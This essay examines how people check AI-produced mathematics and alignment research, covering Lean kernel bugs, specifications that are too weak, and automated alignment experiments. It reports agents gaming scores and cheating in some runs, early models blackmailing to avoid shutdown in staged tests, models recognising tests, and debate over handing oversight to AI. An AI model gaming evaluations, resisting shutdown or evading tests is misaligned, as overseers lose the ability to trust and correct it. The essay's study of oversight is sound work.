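In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it because of a bug. A bug that lets someone prove a contradiction is the most serious kind a proof checker can have, because any statement can then be proved.

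*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes the repair. Another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the disproof because of a different bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through, and that a current copy of nanoda no longer had the second one. Paulson is right about the record, but running a second checker still seems worth the computing time because it forces an attacker to find two bugs instead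 of one.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. It doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into a second programming language and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same method.

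A month later, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Its developer, Breitner, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent attack a Lean kernel without being asked to. Agents do cheat on other tests, so that may change. But the kernel is now the best guarded of the things people have to trust. Running more checkers on the same proof only takes more electricity, but someone who knows the subject still has to check the definitions.

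### Fermat's Last Theorem: one line to judge

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a reviewer's question two months into an intensive check exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. Anthropic's agents translated a later account of Wiles's argument into Lean, filling in every step that mathematicians leave out.

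People contributed very little mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally told the agents which part to do first. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote about 29,500 intermediate theorems and usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it, and another agent found the counterexample. If both had missed the error, the agents could have wasted time on the lemma, but the kernel would have rejected any proof of it.

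Afterwards, the team recompiled everything from source and confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts review by hand. It also ran nanoda. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, then compiled the proof himself on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic, and it passed. Buzzard writes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, that the work taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, since he had already been 99.9% sure of it. He was impressed that agents could now formalise thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days.

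Even a single line can be wrong. A second post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a version that looks fine at first glance:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \ \Rightarrow\ a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because it can still be proved. For example, if the line also required $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be prime, it would be true and have a proof of a few lines, which Lean would accept just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem. People therefore have to look hardest for statements that are easier to prove than the one they meant.

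For Fermat's theorem they can do this in a minute, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents also defined far more difficult objects during the proof. A bad definition there couldn't weaken the final theorem, but it could mislead someone who reuses an intermediate result. The proof contains restricted versions of several famous theorems under their usual names, and the documentation warns that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem."

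### The finite simple groups: definitions that nobody has checked

In October, the company Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same as before. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups. The theorem lists all the finite ones, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

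People did more here than in the Fermat project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The company also consulted group theorists about problems in the published arguments. Most of the problems were misprints and forgotten conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The largest was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that this proof was wrong, though the theorem is true. Axiom's proof takes a different route. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades despite the error, so expert readers are evidently an imperfect standard for judging a machine's proof.

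The statement is much harder to check than Fermat's because it has to define every group on the list, including all 26 sporadic ones. Buzzard counts over 250,000 lines of code in the files behind it, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect its meaning. AI generated this library too, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. Checking the 5,600 lines is manageable. At 300 lines an hour, it would take less than three working days, and a group theorist who needed ten times as long would finish in about five weeks. Reading the whole proof at the faster rate would take around 70 years.

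For now, as Xena Project notes, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents managed to prove it. This is good evidence that the list isn't missing a simple group. If one were missing, perhaps because someone had defined the largest one wrongly, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong, because the theorem would still be true, and probably easier to prove.

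Other researchers have already started to build on this code. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) combines it with a second library to formalise a conjecture that connects the largest sporadic group to functions from number theory. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which grows when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Each new theorem compiles, but mathematicians gradually lose track of which results they can rely on. An update can also change what a definition means without breaking any proof. The only remedy Guu sees is to rely on the judgement of maintainers and experts, as mathematicians usually do, but their time is scarce.

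AI-written definitions probably need more of that time than human ones. Testa (2026) observes in the March lecture slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that they are more likely to miss the intended meaning, because agents are less aware of context. People's own descriptions of a proof can be wrong too. The small website Artificial Wasteland tested the 26 Lean files behind its pages. *The Footprint Moved*, its report, says that six kernels accepted all of them, but that thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

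### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: simpler proofs within days

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counts 290 that come with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily think that a computer has checked the main result. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

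The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced that month, is easier to judge than most. Computer scientists had agreed for decades on what 3-SAT is and what it means to solve it within a given time, so specialists could compare the formal statement with definitions they already used. OpenAI also assigned a team of outside experts to each of its three main results, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). Each team was to read and verify the proof, explain it to others, check that it credited earlier work, and decide how to release the material.

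A machine-checked proof establishes that a claim is true, but the simpler proofs that followed within days let people see why. They also gave people a second reason to believe the result, one that doesn't depend on the kernel or on anyone's translation into Lean. A short proof is often much easier to find once somebody knows that the claim is true and roughly how the first proof works, so people who couldn't have produced the original result could still understand it soon afterwards. This isn't guaranteed, since some true statements may have only very long proofs.

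### Yang–Mills: is it the theorem that OpenAI announced?

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and its predictions agree very well with experiments. But nobody had shown that the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) until OpenAI's model proved it. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts before publishing it. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the experts received a Lean version and a 1,147-page written version, and had to put off the written one while they dealt with the Lean code.

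The experts put most of their effort into checking the theorem's statement. In early November they were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to their second public update, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The formal theorem OpenAI had offered was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts wrote stronger tests. The submission passed them, and by the fourth update, on 25 November, the experts had accepted the result.

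Such a theorem can be too weak. Suppose the theorem is that a quantum theory with certain properties exists. If the properties are very general, a much simpler theory might also have them, such as one whose particles never affect each other. The kernel would accept a proof that used the simpler theory, and a reader couldn't tell from its output that this wasn't the theory physicists use. Someone who knows enough physics has to ask what else would satisfy the theorem.

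The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Proof checkers don't detect missing credit, but mathematicians' reputations and funding depend on being credited, and credit also lets readers compare the new argument with the old one.

Mathematicians objected to the secrecy while the committee worked, and its members conceded that both sides had good arguments. They thought the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of a short, fixed delay. But they accepted that the group holding the material shouldn't set the policy, and they released everything else, marked as unassessed. The weak theorem is a better argument for careful review than for private review, since outsiders might have spotted the problem sooner.

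This is probably the best example so far of people meaningfully influencing work far beyond what they could have done themselves. Five people noticed a serious shortcoming, and the tests changed as a result. They were able to notice it because mathematicians and physicists had spent decades working out what conditions a proper quantum theory would have to satisfy.

### Physics problems without a checker

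Most theoretical physics has no formal definitions to check against. People can grade a model's calculation by comparing its final answer with a physicist's, but if the two differ, either could be wrong.

The standard here is another person's calculation, which becomes less useful as models become more accurate than the people who write the solutions. Suppose a model gets 2% of problems wrong, the human solutions get 4% wrong, and the errors are unrelated. The human is then wrong in about two of every three disagreements. In those cases, a grader that uses the human solution as an answer key would mark the model's correct answer wrong, and training on those grades would make the model worse.

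People could still settle these disputes, because checking a specific error in a calculation is much easier than redoing the calculation from scratch. But they look for an error only when the answers disagree. If the model and the human solution share a mistake, perhaps because both use a formula from the same faulty textbook, the answers agree and nobody checks. The kernel caught the flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem because it accepted no published result without a proof.

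### Sorting a list

The same division of labour could work for software. A person writes a specification, a precise description of what a program must do, and a model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every possible input. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because people can refuse any program that comes without a proof.

Parts of the industry already use narrow versions of this. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions automatic provers that run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. Con-leche is a more ambitious case, since Claude wrote both the program and its proof.

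The hard part is again to avoid a statement that is too weak. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is in ascending order:

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_m$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is trivial and the checker accepts it. The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own, as the list 3, 1, 3 shows:

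| What the specification requires | An output it allows for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | An empty list |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, a permutation of the input | 1, 3, 3 (the only one) |

A permutation contains the same values as the input, each the same number of times. This requirement leaves only one possible output for every list, so any program that meets the specification sorts correctly. The program may still be too slow to be useful, for example if it tries every order of the numbers until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so trying a billion a second could take 77 years.

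For the online shop, the owner could require that customers never pay for more copies of an item than are in stock. A proof of this would rule out the bug in which two people buy the last copy, even if the owner never thought about simultaneous orders, because it has to cover every sequence of events. A test writer would have had to think of that case. But a shop that refuses every order also meets the requirement, so the owner must also require that orders for available items go through. The proof would also rest on an assumption about the database, for example that it locks items as documented.

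A second model can look for such gaps by searching for the most useless program that still meets the specification. People need no expertise to see that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 3. This search resembles attacking a claim in a debate and has the same limit, because the second model may also miss the gap.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect things outside it, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability:

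$$P_W(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $W$ is the world model, $S$ is the specification and $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk that people will accept.

For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification requires that blood sugar almost never falls below a dangerous level. Doctors could examine both without understanding the program, and compare the world model with records from real patients. They could also reuse both when a better program replaces the old one. But if the world model leaves out that exercise also lowers blood sugar, a patient who goes for a run may collapse even though the proof is valid.

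The usual objection is that most important goals are hard to state formally. An owner wants a shop that customers like using, and a government wants an economic policy that leaves people better off, but nobody can write down either goal precisely enough for a proof checker. Even when a goal looks easy to formalise, the formal statement can leave something out. In Wentworth's example of the fusion generator, a model could prove that the design is cheap and produces the promised power. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't cover whether the design could be used to make a bomb, because nobody had thought to include that in the goal.

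A defender of the approach can answer that people don't have to formalise everything they want, only the harms they most need to prevent. This works for some harms. For example, an owner can require that customers' card numbers never leave the company's servers, whatever else the software does. It works badly for others, such as manipulating customers, where people would disagree about many individual cases. A program can track leaked card numbers and dangerous doses because they are events or quantities, but it can't track whether an AI system has persuaded a minister to adopt a bad policy. How much the approach helps therefore depends largely on whether the worst things an AI system could do are things a program can track.

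The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that finding a proof will rarely be an obstacle for long, but they give much less reason for optimism about stating correctly what needs to be proved. It took five experts to find and repair a weakness in the statement of the Yang–Mills theorem, even though the field has unusually precise definitions. Most of what a general-purpose assistant does has no such definitions, and someone would have to invent them first.

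Models could also draft the specifications, which would save a lot of work. People would then have to review them, and Testa's experience suggests that models' drafts would contain more misunderstandings than people's. A reviewer might spend weeks on a 10,000-line description of how a hospital works. A proof checker could find contradictions in it, but the reviewer would have to visit the hospital to find out what it leaves out.

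## 2026: AI agents doing alignment research

Alignment research is hard to check because it often concerns models that nobody has built yet, which leaves reviewers little to compare it with. AI companies still want to hand most of this research to AI agents, because the companies may need far more of it than people could do in time.

In 2023, Leike co-led a new OpenAI team that had given itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. He told Filan in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the team first wanted to build a system that does alignment research about as well as a person. The team would hand tasks over to AI one type at a time, and people would concentrate on whatever was left. Leike wanted AI to end up doing 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 99 of them, one person can contribute to 100 times as many projects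 but spends only an hour on each, so a lot depends on what they do in that hour.

Some alignment research is engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and Leike expected the industry to automate that anyway. He thought alignment researchers should concentrate on automating the choice of what to investigate, a question on which experts often disagree. To train a model to make that choice, people would judge whether a proposed direction looked better than any they could have thought of, rather than wait years to see how the project turned out. These judgments are human ratings of a fuzzy task and have the usual weaknesses. The agents of 2026 did best on problems where a program could do the rating.

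### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels, which Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. Both studies measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as perfect ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

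The agents came up with ideas, ran the experiments, and shared results and code on a forum. People gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as examining the strong model's internals or reweighting the training data. These starting points helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still got almost three times the researchers' score. More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents free to try a small experiment first.

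One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the weak model is wrong on different kinds of example and uses this to combine its label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak model picks B and is right in 60% of such cases. The strong model's odds for A are 4 to 1, and the weak label divides them by 1.5 (60/40). The odds become 8 to 3, so the corrected label gives A a 73% chance of being better.

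The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They found that the model's opinions about the production data were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, if the strong model had given A only 52%, the same calculation would leave A at 42% and the label would not change. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the model's opinion too crudely, and they tested only this one idea.

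The agents' methods transferred better to other small problems. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the researchers' result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. These figures are more informative than the 0.97 on the original test, because the agents could submit answers to that test as often as they liked and so tuned their methods to it. The agents also gamed the scoring in several ways that the researchers had not predicted, and people had to find and disqualify those entries.

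Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would have to choose measures, data and models on which agents can improve the score without merely exploiting quirks of the test. A researcher who picks a bad measure can now misdirect 800 hours of work and still get results that look excellent, whereas a bad idea used to waste a week of the researcher's own time.

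PGR may be an example. A commenter on Leike's January essay objected that researchers can compute it without knowing whether it reflects the problem they care about. Burns and colleagues had already warned that a strong model may copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's mistakes. A method that perfectly corrects the small model's labels might do little about a mistake that both the supervisors and the strong model make.

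For now, people can follow what the agents did. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, as Leike's principle about evaluation predicts. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if agents learn only from results, since a method can score well without anyone understanding it. One remedy they suggest is training agents to make their work legible.

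### Ten failures that people chose

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour instead of a single score, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small model out of it, with about half an hour of training per attempt. People chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they couldn't score well by fixing only the easy cases. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

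The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating, and rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

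For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each got up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. The conditions favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents made dozens or hundreds of attempts. But the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own. Together with the April result, this suggests that agents working on such problems benefit from being given different directions to explore, and much less from good advice about which direction to choose.

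Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Omissions from a benchmark matter more under this arrangement. In the study, for example, a model counts as sycophantic if it gives up a true statement because the user believes something else, so a model that praises every bad poem could pass.

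The agents produced more than 1,600 methods, so the researchers also changed what a person has to read. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed significantly. This prevents an agent from inventing the reason for an experiment after seeing the result, which is one of the most common ways for research to mislead. A person who reads one of these papers still relies on a model to check that it matches the code.

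### Choosing the next experiment

The agents in these studies could try almost anything because each attempt took little compute. Experiments on larger models take much more, so a researcher has to choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model or person described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent implemented them. Models and people each had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

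The researchers measure how much computing time a model saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, doubled only about every 15 months, and its growth did not accelerate.

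All the tasks came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts it was measured against had seen the score. The models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

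Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first repeated an experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If identical runs differ by a point, a half-point gain in one run is not evidence of progress, but it will look like progress in a summary. A supervisor can easily catch this by asking how much scores varied between repeated runs.

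TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of problem, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) does. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. People agreed with each other only an estimated 77% of the time, even after researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only strongly held judgements. People are better than models at this, but their judgements are still far from a reliable guide to which proposal is better.

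### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May that handing alignment research to agents could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming and people review everything, because the agents could make mistakes that reviewers miss. People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find.

The main reason is that training on reviewers' approval, as in RLHF, removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose ten results in a hundred are wrong and reviewers catch eight of them. After more training, ten may still be wrong, but reviewers catch only two because most of the remaining errors are of a kind they overlook. Eight errors then reach the final report instead of two, even though the agents are as accurate as before.

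Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. In one example from the paper, an agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming and saves it under a file name containing "scheming". The model taking the test may see the name and behave well. A reviewer checking the statistics would have no reason to look at file names, although anyone who noticed the problem could fix it in seconds. Agents' arguments might also rest on concepts that people can't follow, and then a reviewer couldn't find the error even by looking in the right place.

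People currently invent the measures and agents optimise them, as in the Anthropic experiments. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures later. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that uses it, and would be harder to spot than a flaw in a single result. By then, people would act like a funding body, which reads what its grant holders submit and decides who gets money next.

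Developers can't safely test a powerful model by releasing it, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models deliberately made deceptive. They then have to judge what the results imply about the model they want to release, and no program can grade that judgment.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their results incorrectly. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is safe. A safe model passes all ten tests, and an unsafe one has an even chance of passing each. A single pass favours "safe" by 2 to 1. If the tests are independent, ten passes favour it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1.

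Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't recognise a test, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes all of them. The strength of the evidence is then

$$\frac{P(\text{ten passes} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{ten passes} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}} \approx 10$$

Someone who began with even odds should now think there is about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. If they had treated the papers as independent, they would have put it at 0.1%. A reviewer who checked every paper would have found nothing wrong.

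More papers of the same kind hardly help. A hundred passes would still favour "safe" by only 10 to 1, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the shared assumption. An experiment that reduced this doubt from 10% to 1% would raise the figure to about 91 to 1 with the original ten papers. The most useful thing a person can do with many favourable results may therefore be to look for the assumptions they share.

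Spotting a shared assumption is easy when two papers name the same technique, but many shared assumptions are less visible. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and their human reviewers share blind spots. The links between findings can also change suddenly, for example if a new model gains an ability that many earlier papers had ruled out. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling would help much in their current form, because neither has a satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

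An agent could pick out the few most important papers for people to read, but then people would depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a small number of new studies. A second agent then tries to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and more accurate predictions indicate a better summary. People would have much less to read, but a summary can pass this test and still repeat an error shared by all the originals.

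### Leike's case for optimism

In January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. A year earlier, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning had cheated on tests and lied, which worried him enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* describes how fairly simple changes to the training data had made a large difference by the end of 2025. Early that year, most models would resort to blackmail in a staged scenario to avoid a shutdown. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour in Anthropic's models was close to zero.

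Much of Leike's evidence comes from automated auditing. One model simulates a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another model grades the conversation. Leike calls this the best measure available, but very imperfect. He also points to other evidence consistent with the results, including fixed tests and users' impressions.

The plan was still the one from 2023, but it now also required that researchers trust the automated researcher more than themselves to do the work well. Leike thinks they can reach that point without first solving the hard fuzzy tasks on which Anthropic had made little progress, because much of alignment research can already be measured, for example by PGR or the results of automated auditing. A model that lacks judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing can try many of them, discard the dull findings and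 replicate the interesting ones until people are confident in them. Leike adds that his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions that need such judgement.

The April experiment supports much of this, since the agents did make up for a lack of judgement by trying many things. But the share of time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Wen and colleagues may have needed only a few days to choose PGR and the chat data, and everything the agents did afterwards depended on that choice. Repeating an experiment also protects only against chance findings, because a flaw in the test will produce the same finding every time.

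A commenter on Leike's essay raised the problem of correlated errors. Science can be trustworthy even though individual scientists often judge badly, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. That protection disappears if one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research in a field. People can't solve this by checking only the fuzzy parts, because all of the work involves judgement. An agent that writes a program, for example, also decides what to plot and which odd results to report. The commenter added that such judgement may get worse as models surpass human abilities, because they will have fewer human examples to learn from.

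Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. He thought this would let people notice these errors and correct them by changing the agents' instructions. He wrote that most small judgement calls probably don't matter much, but he named models' performance on fuzzy tasks as one of the plan's biggest weak points. As for the lack of examples, a model that only has to match human researchers can learn from them.

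His reply is convincing for errors that people can recognise. These errors may even be easier to fix than the scattered errors of human scientists, since one change to the instructions corrects every copy of the agent. But his reply doesn't help with an error that the agents and their reviewers share, because nobody would report it.

### Measurable, empirical and conceptual research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explains part of this disagreement by dividing alignment research according to how people can tell whether it is any good:

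| Research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | They see whether a number improves | Raising PGR, or making a model less sycophantic |
| Empirical | They run experiments, make predictions and test those | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Conceptual | They think about it and argue | Describing a new danger, or an overall plan for safety |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical research. Physicists and biologists also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, and they have made steady progress with a lot of agreement. They have used experiments and mathematics to find their mistakes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, lacks these checks. People never learn whether their views were right, and they have disagreed about the same questions for a very long time.

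Conceptual research can become empirical over time. Carlsmith counts the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modelling as conceptual because nobody could properly test the ideas at the time. A few years later, researchers were running experiments on all three.

That suggests automating empirical research first, where people can still judge the results, and using it to improve methods for judging everything else. Thousands of experiments could show which forms of debate work and how well researchers can read a model's internal workings. Carlsmith thinks this might be enough to build an AI researcher as good as the best human researchers, without a major conceptual advance. But he also says the argument for trusting such a system is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many different pieces of evidence into one judgement about risk.

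Both of Anthropic's experiments and most of the TasteVal tasks belong in the top row of the table. Their success is strong evidence about research whose results can be measured well, but only weak evidence about other research.

### Deferring to the agents' judgement

Leike said in 2023 that people should always stay involved, even long after they stop understanding everything AI systems do. Joshua Clymer, in the 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, and Ryan Greenblatt have both written about how developers might instead defer to AI systems' judgement on safety. Carlsmith calls the final stage "hand-off", when people no longer play any meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe or good.

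Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan, which draws partly on Clymer's essay, for handing alignment research to AI agents step by step. People first satisfy themselves that one agent isn't scheming. That agent then helps produce the evidence about a slightly more capable successor, which does the same for the next one, and people do less of the work at each stage. The agents become fully responsible once they are better than people at every part of the work.

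One argument for deferring to AI is that people are slow. If AI systems improve within months and safety research has to wait for human reviewers, the research will come too late. People may also be worse judges than the AI by then. In the experiments on assisted judging, people who saw an AI's answer often did no better than if they had simply accepted it, and some overruled it when it was right.

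The main difficulty is knowing when the agents deserve trust. People can test an agent's judgement on questions they know the answers to, but they would rely on it for questions they don't. Carlsmith therefore recommends examining how the agent produced the work as well as the work itself. People trust a colleague's result partly because they believe the colleague was trying to get it right. To trust an agent for the same reason, they need evidence about how it behaves when nobody can check its work. Researchers can look for patterns in its behaviour across many tasks or examine the model's internals, though a scheming model could interfere with both methods.

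Carlsmith also describes a middle course, in which the agents keep working while people read the output as it appears and intervene only if they see a problem. This adds almost no delay and lets people correct the errors they notice, but they would still miss the errors that they would miss in a review. In either arrangement, the last decision that people clearly control is whether to let the agents go ahead, which they would base on a safety assessment.

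### Outsiders check a safety assessment

Developers already write such assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to mid-July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

The argument for "low" rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has thought of the right dangers. Each claim is a fuzzy judgement based on a lot of evidence, and the claims aren't independent. For example, one limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the tests for hidden abilities and for misalignment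 could both be too favourable for the same reason, as with the ten papers that share one assumption. Claude reviewed the assessment.

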